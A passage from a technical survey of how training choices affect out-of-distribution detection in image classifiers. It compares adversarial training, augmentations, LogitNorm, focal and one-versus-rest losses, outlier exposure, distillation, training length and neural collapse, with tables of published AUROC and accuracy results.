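| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 72.13 | 85.86 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 2 | 69.13 | 83.42 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | 63.94 | 80.26 |
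| $\ell_\infty$ | 8 | 54.55 | 70.62 |

Up to an $\ell_2$ size of 0.1, AUROC stays within about half a point of ordinary training and accuracy within about one point. Beyond that, both fall together. At the largest $\ell_\infty$ size, accuracy is 21 points lower and AUROC 18 points lower, and average FPR95 has risen from 42% to 73%. At a given accuracy, the choice of norm matters little, since the networks with about 63% accuracy under either norm both have an AUROC of about 80%.

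According to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, adversarial training compresses the margins between logits, and as accuracy falls, detection worsens more steeply for MSP and GEN than for KNN. A one-hot label therefore doesn't guarantee large logits. If the worst-case change to a dog image keeps making the network classify it as a cat, the loss penalizes high confidence, and the network probably learns smaller gaps between logits. Misclassified ID images also tend to get low softmax confidence, so a network that makes more errors has more ID images that look unfamiliar.

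Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious features, including the patterns that adversarial changes exploit, hurt detection. These results count against the claim about those patterns. Adversarial training targets them, but none of the 14 adversarially trained networks detects OOD images better than the network with ordinary training.

Accuracy does not fully explain the differences in AUROC, though. A network trained only on stylised images has an accuracy of 60.2% and an AUROC of 84.7%, about five points above the AUROC of adversarially trained networks with slightly higher accuracy. Its AUROC is still more than four points below the ordinary baseline's, so stylised training belongs with the changes that are too strong.

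### Comparing image changes with label changes

The same study allows a comparison of augmentations at similar accuracy. The numbers are again averages over all 21 methods:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| RandAugment, 270 epochs | 77.65 | 88.78 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 87.29 |
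| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |

Three of the four networks trained with image-only augmentations perform slightly below the baseline, whereas Zhang and colleagues found gains for MSP. Their results for ASH and ReAct suggest that this is because the average includes methods like these, which lose far-OOD performance when the activations change. But the losses are under two points, compared with five for mixup and more than nine for CutMix.

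The closest comparison is between PixMix and mixup, since both blend a photograph with another picture. PixMix keeps the photograph's one-hot label, while mixup splits the label between the two pictures. At nearly the same accuracy, PixMix is about four points better at detection after 90 epochs and three points better after 180. They also blend in different pictures, so the label isn't the only difference between them.

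The CIFAR-10 results from Xiong and colleagues support the same conclusion. TrivialAugment alone gives max-logit AUROCs of 92.2% (near) and 95.3% (far). Adding random erasing, label smoothing, mixup and CutMix lowers them to 85.9% and 92.1%, but raises the KNN AUROCs slightly, from 92.3% and 95.3% to 92.8% and 96.3%. Random erasing helps a little on its own, so the drop in max-logit AUROC comes from label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which change the label. The network trained with all these methods still has better features for detection than any network in the CIFAR-10 table above.

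## The choice of loss function

Most of the training changes described so far alter the images or labels and keep cross-entropy as the loss. Replacing the loss, or adding a term to it, directly changes the gradient with respect to the logits.

### Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging logits

A logit vector has a length, $\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_C^2}$, and a direction, the unit vector $\hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert$. The direction alone determines the predicted class, but the loss depends on both:

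$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\lVert v \rVert \hat{v}_y}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\lVert v \rVert \hat{v}_i}}$$

Doubling the logits of a correctly classified training image lowers its loss. If the logits are 2, 0 and 0 and the first class is correct, doubling them lowers the loss from 0.240 to 0.036. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that lengthening the logit vector without changing its direction never lowers the probability of the predicted class.

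Training with cross-entropy therefore tends to lengthen the logit vectors. This also affects inputs outside the training set, because the network applies the same weights to every input. Doubling the weights and offsets of the final layer, for example, doubles the logits of every input. An unfamiliar input with logits of 1, 0 and 0 would go from an MSP of 0.58 to 0.79, the same confidence that the familiar image had before the doubling. Wei and colleagues observed this kind of growth in a WRN-40-2 trained on CIFAR-10, where the average length of the logit vector rose during training for both CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers.

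A network can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs and still detect them well. Doubling every logit leaves the AUROC of the max logit unchanged but can change the AUROC of the MSP. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −3 give an MSP of 0.73, and logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 give 0.69. After doubling, the MSPs are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second input ranks higher. The MSP depends on all the logits at small scales but mostly on the gap between the top two at large scales. Doubling improves detection in this example only if the second input is the familiar one.

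### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues proposed LogitNorm, which divides the logits by their length before computing the loss:

$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{v_y/(\tau \lVert v \rVert)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{v_i/(\tau \lVert v \rVert)}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is a temperature, and every normalised vector has length $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, logits of (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) both become (1, 0, 0) and give a loss of 0.551. Scaling the logits no longer changes the loss, so training can lower the loss only by turning the logit vector towards the correct class.

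The temperature limits how low the loss can go. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is at least $\log(1 + (C-1)e^{-2/\tau})$, which is 0.797 for ten classes at $\tau = 1$. The true minimum is higher because their bound allows a unit vector to have a 1 in the correct position and −1 everywhere else, which is impossible. The correct entry of a unit vector can exceed all the others by at most $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$, or about 1.05 for ten classes, so even a perfect classifier's loss cannot fall below 1.42 at $\tau = 1$. This high minimum makes training difficult. At the $\tau = 0.04$ that they used for CIFAR-10, the gap divided by $\tau$ can reach 26 and the minimum loss is practically zero. They tuned $\tau$ with Gaussian noise as the stand-in for OOD inputs, so the choice did not depend on the test sets.

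The normalisation applies only during training. At test time, Wei and colleagues computed the MSP from the ordinary logits, whose lengths still vary from input to input. They also tested a simpler alternative, the logit penalty, which adds a multiple of the logit vector's length to cross-entropy. The lengths below are averages for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, and the detection results are MSP averages over six OOD sets:

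| Loss | Length, ID | Length, OOD | OOD length as share of ID | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 85% | 49.52 | 91.55 |
| Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 92% | 57.62 | 73.27 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 33% | 15.65 | 96.91 |

The logit penalty and LogitNorm both produce shorter logits than cross-entropy, but only LogitNorm improves detection. The penalty shortens ID logits by a slightly larger proportion than OOD logits, as label smoothing and mixing do, and lowers AUROC by 18 points. LogitNorm shortens OOD logits much more than ID logits. Wei and colleagues measured this difference but did not derive it, and no term in the loss requires it because the loss is computed without OOD images.

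### LogitNorm's results on CIFAR

The main experiments used a WRN-40-2 trained for 200 epochs, repeated with five random seeds. The six OOD sets were textures, house numbers and four sets of scenes. In each cell, cross-entropy comes before the arrow and LogitNorm after it:

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52 → 15.65 | 91.55 → 96.91 | 79.82 → 58.35 | 75.10 → 85.75 |
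| ODIN | 40.32 → 12.95 | 87.21 → 97.37 | 70.71 → 58.13 | 81.38 → 85.65 |
| Energy | 26.82 → 19.14 | 93.07 → 96.09 | 70.87 → 65.46 | 81.45 → 84.84 |
| GradNorm | 58.98 → 17.78 | 72.29 → 96.34 | 87.01 → 61.89 | 52.84 → 81.41 |

ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and slightly shifts the input's pixels before computing the MSP. All four scores improve, and energy improves least in FPR95. Wei and colleagues had to change the energy score to suit the short logit vectors. They divided the logits by 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.01 on CIFAR-100 before exponentiating, then scaled the result back. On CIFAR-100 the adjusted score exceeds the largest logit by at most 0.05, so it is almost the same as the max-logit score.

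Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was nearly the same with both losses, 75.12% with one and 75.23% with the other. A ResNet-34 and a DenseNet, another convolutional design, gave similar improvements on CIFAR-10.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the OOD set. For the CIFAR-100 network, LogitNorm raised the MSP's AUROC from 78.6% to 92.5% on house numbers and from 83.6% to 97.6% on one set of scenes. On Places365, another set of scenes, AUROC rose from 75.6% to 77.1% and FPR95 fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

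LogitNorm also makes the raw probabilities much too low, even though it gives the better detector here. The ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.2% to 67.0%, consistent with an average confidence of about 28% at 95% accuracy. Dividing all logits by one constant, fitted on held-out ID data, lowered the ECE to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% that cross-entropy reached with the same correction.

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that many methods designed for OOD detection, including LogitNorm, make confidence worse at failure prediction, which means separating correct predictions from wrong ones. They attribute this to low confidence on correctly classified ID inputs, which moves those inputs closer to the misclassified ones.

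### LogitNorm on larger benchmarks

The gains are much smaller in the 2025 comparison by Xiong and colleagues, which uses the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. Their table compares LogitNorm with the MSP against a plain network with the max-logit score, so both the loss and the score differ. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results for a plain network with the MSP fill the gap. All three AUROC columns are averages of near-OOD and far-OOD results:

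| ID dataset | Plain, MSP | Plain, max-logit | LogitNorm, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0 | 80.36 | 80.00 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.7 | 87.00 | 87.85 |
| ImageNet-1K | 80.6 | 83.02 | 83.08 |

With the MSP, LogitNorm raises AUROC by about one point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and by 2.5 points on ImageNet-1K. In the original CIFAR-100 experiment, the gain was more than ten points. Switching from the MSP to the max logit, without retraining, would give nearly the same AUROC as LogitNorm with the MSP on all three datasets.

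LogitNorm has a lower FPR95 than the plain max logit on ImageNet-200 (40.3% against 46.9%) and ImageNet-1K (49.9% against 53.0%). On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 is higher (58.3% against 56.1%), and its accuracy is about a point lower (76.34% against 77.26%). These differences are all much smaller than the originally reported drop in FPR95 on CIFAR-10, from 49.5% to 15.7%.

The test sets probably explain much of the change. The original six sets contained no near-OOD images, while near-OOD sets make up half of each 2025 average. The two studies also used different networks, and MSP was a weak baseline on the original CIFAR-100 network trained without LogitNorm. It reached 75.1%, while the energy score reached 81.5% on the same network, so changing only the score gave about six of the ten points that LogitNorm gained.

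*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of feature collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm and proposes a revised loss to avoid them. Part of its analysis compares how widely the training features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 spread across different directions. Feature collapse could harm scores that use features directly, such as KNN, and an evaluation with the MSP alone would not show this.

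An older approach normalises the features and the final layer's weights instead of the logits. Each class score is then the cosine of the angle between an input's features and that class's weights. Generalized ODIN does this and also divides the cosines by a number the network computes from the input. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.1% for Generalized ODIN and 96.9% for LogitNorm. LogitNorm works with the usual detection scores, whereas the cosine methods need their own.

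### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the softmax but reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the focal loss for logits of 2, 0 and 0 is 0.011 when the first class is correct, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.00004. The loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so unlike with label smoothing, no finite gap between the correct logit and the others minimizes it. But doubling the logits reduces focal loss by only 0.011, compared with 0.204 for cross-entropy.

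The gradient shows the same effect. On every logit, the focal gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times

$$(1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \log p_y$$

Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ multiplies the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits by about 0.6 when the correct class has probability 0.5, but by only 0.004 when it has probability 0.965. It therefore almost stops enlarging the logits of easy images while it continues to train on difficult ones.

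This should make ID logits smaller and the network less confident. Whether it helps detection again depends on how much the logits of OOD inputs shrink, which the formula does not determine. It may hurt detection, because logits shrink most for the easy ID images that would otherwise have the largest ones.

Evidence on how focal loss affects OOD detection is scarce. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor *One Model, Many Behaviors* includes a network trained with it. Zhu and colleagues discuss focal loss as a calibration method and cite work showing that it produces well-calibrated networks, but they find that many popular calibration methods make failure prediction worse. Neither result measures how well a network separates ID from OOD inputs, so an engineer considering focal loss for a detector would need to test it on OOD data.

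### One-versus-rest losses

Softmax makes the classes compete for a fixed amount of probability. A one-versus-rest loss instead asks a separate yes-or-no question for each class, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$:

$$L_{\text{OvR}} = -\log \sigma(v_y) - \sum_{j \ne y} \log\left(1 - \sigma(v_j)\right)$$

The one-versus-rest loss, also called binary cross-entropy, gives the logits an absolute meaning. If the first class is correct, softmax cross-entropy is 0.240 for logits of (2, 0, 0) and also for (5, 3, 3), because the differences between the logits are the same. The one-versus-rest loss is 1.51 for the first set and 6.10 for the second, because the second gives two wrong classes high probabilities. The network can also reject every class by making all the logits negative, which softmax cannot express.

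In principle, this suits the max-logit score, which uses the absolute size of the largest logit. However, the loss does not limit logit growth, because with one-hot labels it keeps falling as the correct logit rises and the others drop.

Several networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors* offer an indirect test. The A recipes in timm, a public library of image models, train a ResNet-50 with a one-versus-rest loss. They also use mixup and CutMix, as torchvision's v2 recipe does with softmax. The detection results are averages over 21 scores and eight OOD sets:

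| Recipe | Loss | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | Softmax | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| Torchvision v2 | Softmax | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |
| timm A1 | One-versus-rest | 80.14 | 84.65 | 57.85 |
| timm A2 | One-versus-rest | 79.86 | 86.74 | 55.11 |
| timm A3 | One-versus-rest | 77.45 | 79.07 | 72.55 |
| timm A1h | One-versus-rest | 80.15 | 75.69 | 69.05 |

The A1 and A2 networks are within about a point of torchvision v2's accuracy, and their AUROCs are 10 to 12 points higher. Both are still worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the original baseline. A1h, a more heavily regularised version of A1, has the same accuracy as A1 but an AUROC nine points lower, so the loss alone does not prevent detection from getting worse.

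The recipes differ in other ways, including the optimiser and the strength of the augmentation. The A recipes label a mixed image of a dog and a cat as fully containing both, which removes the uncertain label that mixing normally introduces. This could explain part of their advantage over torchvision v2. The results are averaged over 21 scores, so they do not show whether the max logit benefits most.

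Minimum others score (MOS) falls between softmax and one-versus-rest. It sorts the classes into groups, applies a separate softmax to each group and adds an extra class, "others", to every group. An input looks unfamiliar if all groups assign it to "others". In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, MOS nearly matched max logit on CIFAR-100 (80.3% AUROC). It did much worse on ImageNet-200 (75.2% against 87.0%) and on ImageNet-1K (77.8% against 83.0%), where classification accuracy was also lower (72.8% against 76.2%).

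### Supervised contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training applies its loss to the features and leaves the logits until later. Each training image $i$ has a feature vector $z_i$ scaled to length one, and the loss compares it with the other images in the same batch:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p / T}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a / T}}$$

$P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same label, and $T$ is a temperature. The loss falls when images of the same class have similar features and images of different classes do not. After this stage, engineers train a linear classifier on the features to produce logits.

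*One Model, Many Behaviors* includes one ResNet-50 trained this way. It also tests several self-supervised networks, which learned their features without labels and received a classifier afterwards. The results are again averages over 21 scores and eight OOD sets:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37 | 79.02 | 63.43 |
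| SimCLRv2 | 74.96 | 87.99 | 41.76 |
| DINO | 75.32 | 87.46 | 40.19 |
| SwAV | 75.33 | 84.07 | 53.38 |

Supervised contrastive training raises accuracy by more than a point but lowers AUROC by ten points. SimCLRv2 and DINO are slightly less accurate than the baseline but detect unfamiliar inputs about as well. Training a classifier on features learned beforehand therefore doesn't necessarily harm detection. The supervised contrastive loss may harm it by pulling all the images of a class together, which discards variation within the class that could help to identify an unfamiliar image. The cause is uncertain, though, because the networks also differ in augmentation and schedule, and only one used this loss.

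A loss function may improve some detection scores even if it doesn't improve the average over many scores. Sun and colleagues found that the KNN score detects better with supervised contrastive features than with cross-entropy features. This makes sense because the KNN score is based on distances between features, which the contrastive loss directly shapes.

KNN has less of an advantage in the 2025 comparison, which includes NPOS, a method that combines a related loss on the features with artificial outliers. With the KNN score, NPOS reached an AUROC of 80.3% on CIFAR-100 and 86.9% on ImageNet-200, compared with 81.3% and 86.5% for a plain network with the same score. NPOS lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-200 from 44.7% to 41.9%. These changes are small, and NPOS needs a different training procedure.

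### Outlier exposure

The losses above use ID images only. Outlier exposure also trains on auxiliary outliers, with uniform probabilities as their target. Softmax gives equal probabilities only when all the logits are equal, so the outlier term removes the gaps between logits on the outliers, while cross-entropy keeps them on ID images. This difference directly helps detection with the MSP, but it may help less with the max logit and the energy score, because adding the same number to every logit changes those scores without changing the outlier term.

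Lee and Cheon fine-tuned WRN-40-2 classifiers with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary outliers. They then used each fine-tuned network as a teacher for a new network of the same design. The results show accuracy first and ECE second:

| ID dataset | Plain | Outlier exposure | Student of the exposed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.02 / 2.38 | 96.82 / 2.65 | 97.17 / 2.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.12 / 3.85 | 94.74 / 4.07 | 95.10 / 3.49 |
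| CIFAR-100 | 76.63 / 12.06 | 75.58 / 14.79 | 76.80 / 10.61 |

Outlier exposure improved detection, but it lowered accuracy and raised ECE on all three datasets. The harm was largest on CIFAR-100. One plausible reason is that some of Tiny ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects resemble CIFAR-100's classes, so training the network to give even probabilities on those images also makes it less sure about some ID images.

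The choice of outliers also affects which inputs the network detects. One exposed network had an AUROC of 99.99% on Tiny ImageNet, the source of its training outliers, but only 84.3% on handwritten digits. The first figure is therefore little evidence of how well the network detects new kinds of input. When Lee and Cheon added digits to the training outliers, detection became almost perfect on all their test sets, but they note that a network can't be exposed to every possible kind of outlier.

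Zhu and colleagues list both outlier exposure and LogitNorm among the methods that often harm failure prediction. Outlier exposure can improve OOD detection but harm failure prediction because lowering confidence on anything that resembles an outlier can also lower it on unusual ID images that the model classifies correctly.

### Distillation from an exposed network

Distillation trains a student network on the probabilities that a teacher network gives for each training image, combined with the usual labels:

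$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y, p) + \alpha\, H(p_{\text{teacher}}, p)$$

Distillation with a teacher that always gives uniform probabilities is label smoothing. A trained teacher might instead give one photograph of a cat a 4% probability of being a dog and a 0.1% probability of being a lorry, and give another photograph of a cat a much higher probability of being a dog. The student therefore learns how uncertain to be about each image and which other classes should get some probability.

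Lee and Cheon trained the students on ID images only, with no outliers. Besides the WRN-40-2 student, they trained a DenseNet with half as many parameters. The AUROCs for one exposed teacher and its two students were:

| OOD set | Exposed teacher | WRN-40-2 student | DenseNet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.28 | 90.95 | 93.30 |
| Clothing | 95.16 | 96.03 | 96.61 |
| House numbers | 94.19 | 94.50 | 94.19 |
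| Scenes (LSUN) | 99.99 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.99 | 99.78 | 99.83 |

The students kept almost all of the teacher's detection performance and outperformed it on digits by 6.7 and 9.0 points. They also recovered the accuracy lost through outlier exposure and had lower ECE than the plain networks. On CIFAR-100, the student was 1.2 points more accurate than the teacher and slightly more accurate than the plain network.

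In this experiment, changing the labels improves detection, whereas label smoothing harms it. The teacher's soft labels must contain information about how to separate ID from OOD inputs, since the student sees no outliers. Lee and Cheon also found that students of ordinary teachers had AUROCs close to their teachers', so the benefit depends on the teacher being a good detector. They leave open how to produce such labels without first training a teacher on outliers.

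## Training length and fine-tuning

Training on one-hot labels keeps enlarging the logits, so the scores of ID and OOD inputs can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. In the ImageNet-200 ablation, extending training from 100 to 200 epochs did not change the plain network's max-logit AUROC. But several studies that tested the same network at several points during training, mostly on CIFAR-10, found that detection improves at first and then gets worse while accuracy is still rising.

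### A peak partway through training

In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the energy score's FPR95 on three OOD sets while they trained a network on CIFAR-10. By about epoch 60, the training loss was small and detection was good. Between then and epoch 100, FPR95 got worse although test accuracy kept improving. The network became more confident on both ID and OOD images, and the two groups' scores overlapped more.

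Ordinary overfitting shows up as a rising test loss. Here the test loss was still falling, so an engineer would not be able to tell from the usual training curves that detection was getting worse.

Zhu, Li and colleagues also compared the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) with the last one under other learning-rate schedules and network designs, and on CIFAR-100. The best checkpoint always detected unfamiliar inputs better than the last. This is weak evidence that detection peaks before training ends, because the best of many checkpoints would beat the last one even if detection only fluctuated at random. The steady worsening after epoch 60 is better evidence.

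Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found a similar curve in *Average of Pruning*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used LSUN scenes as the OOD set. AUROC rose along with accuracy, then fell as the training error approached zero, although the test error was still dropping. Late in training, AUROC swung sharply between neighbouring checkpoints while test accuracy barely changed.

### Two explanations for the decline

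Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical training images. Networks tend to learn typical examples first. The images that the network still misclassified at epoch 60 lay close to the boundary between classes, and many looked atypical. To correctly classify a dog half hidden in a cluttered room, for example, the network has to associate dogs with features that few other dog images have. Unfamiliar images may share those features and so get higher scores. The researchers also tuned the network on typical and atypical images separately, and concluded that continued training on the atypical ones may impair detection.

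Cheng and colleagues blame excess capacity instead. A network with more weights than it needs goes on to learn many weak features that ID and OOD images have in common. They illustrate this with a toy problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature has a mean of 1 or −1 for ID inputs, depending on the class, and a mean of 0 for OOD inputs. Another $d$ features have a tiny mean, $\eta$ or $-\eta$, for ID and OOD inputs alike. All the features have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of

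$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

and the detector accepts an input if $|f(x)|$ is above a threshold. The shared features help to tell the two classes apart, so accuracy rises with $d$, but they also raise $|f(x)|$ for OOD inputs. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, these assumptions imply:

| Shared features $d$ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 66.6 |
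| 50,000 | 99.3 | 61.3 |

AUROC rises and then falls while accuracy only rises, as in the real training curves, but AUROC changes by just a few points. Cheng and colleagues plot a much sharper deterioration because they keep the detector's threshold fixed. Part of that deterioration occurs because the scores of ID and OOD inputs rise together, and an engineer could correct that part by resetting the threshold.

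Their experiment with network width is more direct. As they widened a 28-layer residual network, test accuracy rose steadily, while AUROC rose and then fell. This supports the capacity account, but a wider network can also memorise more unusual images. The two explanations may describe the same process, and neither group ran an experiment that separates them.

### Returning to the earlier stage

If unusual images cause the decline, making the network forget them should restore detection. The method in *Unleashing Mask* does this without having to identify them. It starts with a finished network and switches off a small random share of the weights in every layer, roughly 0.5% to 3%. The damaged network tends to misclassify the unusual images first, so its average training loss, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an estimate of the loss before the network learned them. The method then fine-tunes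 the undamaged network on ID data with the loss

$$L_{\text{UM}} = |\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}}| + \ell_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\ell$ is the network's current cross-entropy. Suppose the reference is 0.05 and the finished network's loss is 0.001. Minimising $L_{\text{UM}}$ then raises the cross-entropy until it reaches 0.05, and lowers it again if it overshoots. Because $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant, the last term has no effect on training.

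Fine-tuning in this way lowers accuracy, so the researchers also offer a variant called UMAP. It leaves the weights alone and learns which of them to switch off. The full network still classifies, and the reduced one supplies the detection score. These are the results for a DenseNet-101 with the energy score, averaged over several OOD sets:

| ID dataset | Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
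| CIFAR-10 | Finished | 94.01 | 92.07 | 42.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unleashing Mask | 92.80 | 93.73 | 33.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | UMAP | 94.01 | 93.97 | 30.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Finished | 74.86 | 76.29 | 78.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unleashing Mask | 64.55 | 76.22 | 74.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | UMAP | 74.86 | 75.57 | 72.21 |

On CIFAR-10 the method clearly recovers some detection ability and lowers accuracy by about a point or not at all. The evidence is mixed on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 improves by four to six points but AUROC does not, and the fine-tuned version loses ten points of accuracy.

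The CIFAR-10 gain also depends on the OOD set, and Unleashing Mask mostly recovers the ability to detect images that clearly differ from the training data. It cut FPR95 from 57.1% to 41.6% on textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. On CIFAR-100, the OOD set most similar to CIFAR-10, FPR95 stayed at 54.6% and AUROC fell from 89.0% to 88.3%.

### Why ordinary early stopping doesn't help

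Stopping training early sounds like a simpler way to get the same network. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this along with two common remedies for overfitting, stronger weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. All the networks below trained on CIFAR-10, and the scores are again energy:

| Training | DenseNet-101: accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | WRN-40-4: accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
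|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.67 | 92.72 | 38.30 | 93.86 | 87.69 | 58.47 |
| Early stopping | 93.69 | 92.75 | 37.84 | 93.99 | 88.07 | 67.61 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 92.07 | 90.86 | 47.64 | 93.16 | 89.77 | 50.23 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 82.55 | 84.29 | 68.17 | 94.20 | 89.94 | 51.13 |
| Unleashing Mask | 92.76 | 93.58 | 33.66 | 92.68 | 91.74 | 40.40 |
| UMAP | 93.69 | 93.17 | 36.11 | 93.86 | 88.84 | 50.23 |

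Early stopping made almost no difference for the DenseNet and raised FPR95 by nine points on the WRN. It didn't help because the stopping rule kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy, and accuracy was still improving after detection had peaked. Finding the detection peak would have required tuning on OOD images, and later unfamiliar inputs may not resemble those images.

The researchers conclude that the usual remedies for overfitting bring limited benefits and often reduce accuracy more. This conclusion fits the DenseNet results better than the WRN results. On the WRN, dropout raised accuracy slightly and improved AUROC more than UMAP did, although Unleashing Mask still performed much better than both.

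### Neighbouring checkpoints and weight averaging

Related experiments on CIFAR-10 were more favourable to long training. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, trained a VGG-16 and a DenseNet for 300 epochs and tested them every ten epochs, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set. They detected outliers with the MSP and OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the softmax by comparing an input's outputs with those of the training data. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy, but the detectors missed a larger share of outliers at the most accurate epochs.

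In one comparison between Henriksson and colleagues' DenseNets, adding a variable learning rate to augmented training raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.6% and the MSP's AUROC from 84.8% to 87.5%, but also raised the share of missed outliers from 70.4% to 73.9%. They suggest overconfidence from overfitting as one cause of the increase in missed outliers. They also point out that Tiny ImageNet shares some classes with CIFAR-10, so some of the "missed" outliers are pictures that a good classifier should accept. This overlap would make missed outliers increase with accuracy even if detection were not getting worse.

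*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to four networks and added the ODIN score and two OOD sets, house numbers and Gaussian noise. The near-linear link between accuracy and AUROC held on Tiny ImageNet, but not clearly on the two added sets. The VGG-16 detected noise less well at its later, more accurate epochs, and its most accurate checkpoint had an MSP AUROC of only 33% on noise.

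More worryingly, checkpoints whose accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other differed in AUROC by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 on images of house numbers. Poor tuning might explain some of this variation for ODIN and OpenMax, but the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which has nothing to tune, also varied.

Cheng and colleagues traced the swings to the network's weights. When they moved the weights of a finished ResNet-18 slightly in a random direction, AUROC changed sharply. Their remedy was to average the weights from all the checkpoints after some epoch $t_0$:

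$$\theta^{\text{avg}}_{t+1} = \tau\,\theta^{\text{avg}}_t + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad \tau = \frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}$$

This value of $\tau$ gives every checkpoint roughly equal weight. The averaged network's AUROC was much steadier across epochs for several scores, but it still declined late in training. To reduce the decline, they pruned the network by repeatedly training it, deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero, and resetting the rest to their values from early in training. The decline weakened as they removed more weights.

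Weight averaging also raised far-OOD AUROC slightly in the ablation by Xiong and colleagues. They compared only finished networks, so the experiment does not show whether averaging made detection steadier or better.

### Neural collapse

Training that continues after the error on the training set reaches zero has a striking effect on the features. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) named it neural collapse and described four changes that happen together:

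- The features of all training images in a class converge on a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible. Three classes would sit 120 degrees apart.
- The final layer's weights for each class align with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

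*NECO* (2023) gives a reason to expect longer training to improve detection with softmax scores. It reports that as training continues past zero error, the average feature vector of the OOD inputs becomes more nearly perpendicular to the class means. Because the weights align with those means, an input perpendicular to all of them gets similar, small logits for every class, apart from the offsets, and therefore a low MSP and a low max logit.

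But the *NECO* result is about the average of the OOD features. If half the OOD images have features that lean towards the class mean for dogs and the other half have features that lean away from it, the average can be perpendicular to that mean even though half the images get high dog scores. The curves from *Unleashing Mask* and *Average of Pruning* are based on scores for individual images, and they show detection getting worse.

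Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG-17 trained on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse gave better detection with the energy score (a correlation of 0.77 over four OOD sets) but were worse starting points for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60). Later layers in a network differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse, so these correlations don't show how longer training would affect the last layer.

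Stronger neural collapse does not guarantee better logit-based scores. Harun and colleagues note that label smoothing intensifies neural collapse, but label smoothing lowered the max logit's AUROC on all three datasets that Xiong and colleagues tested.

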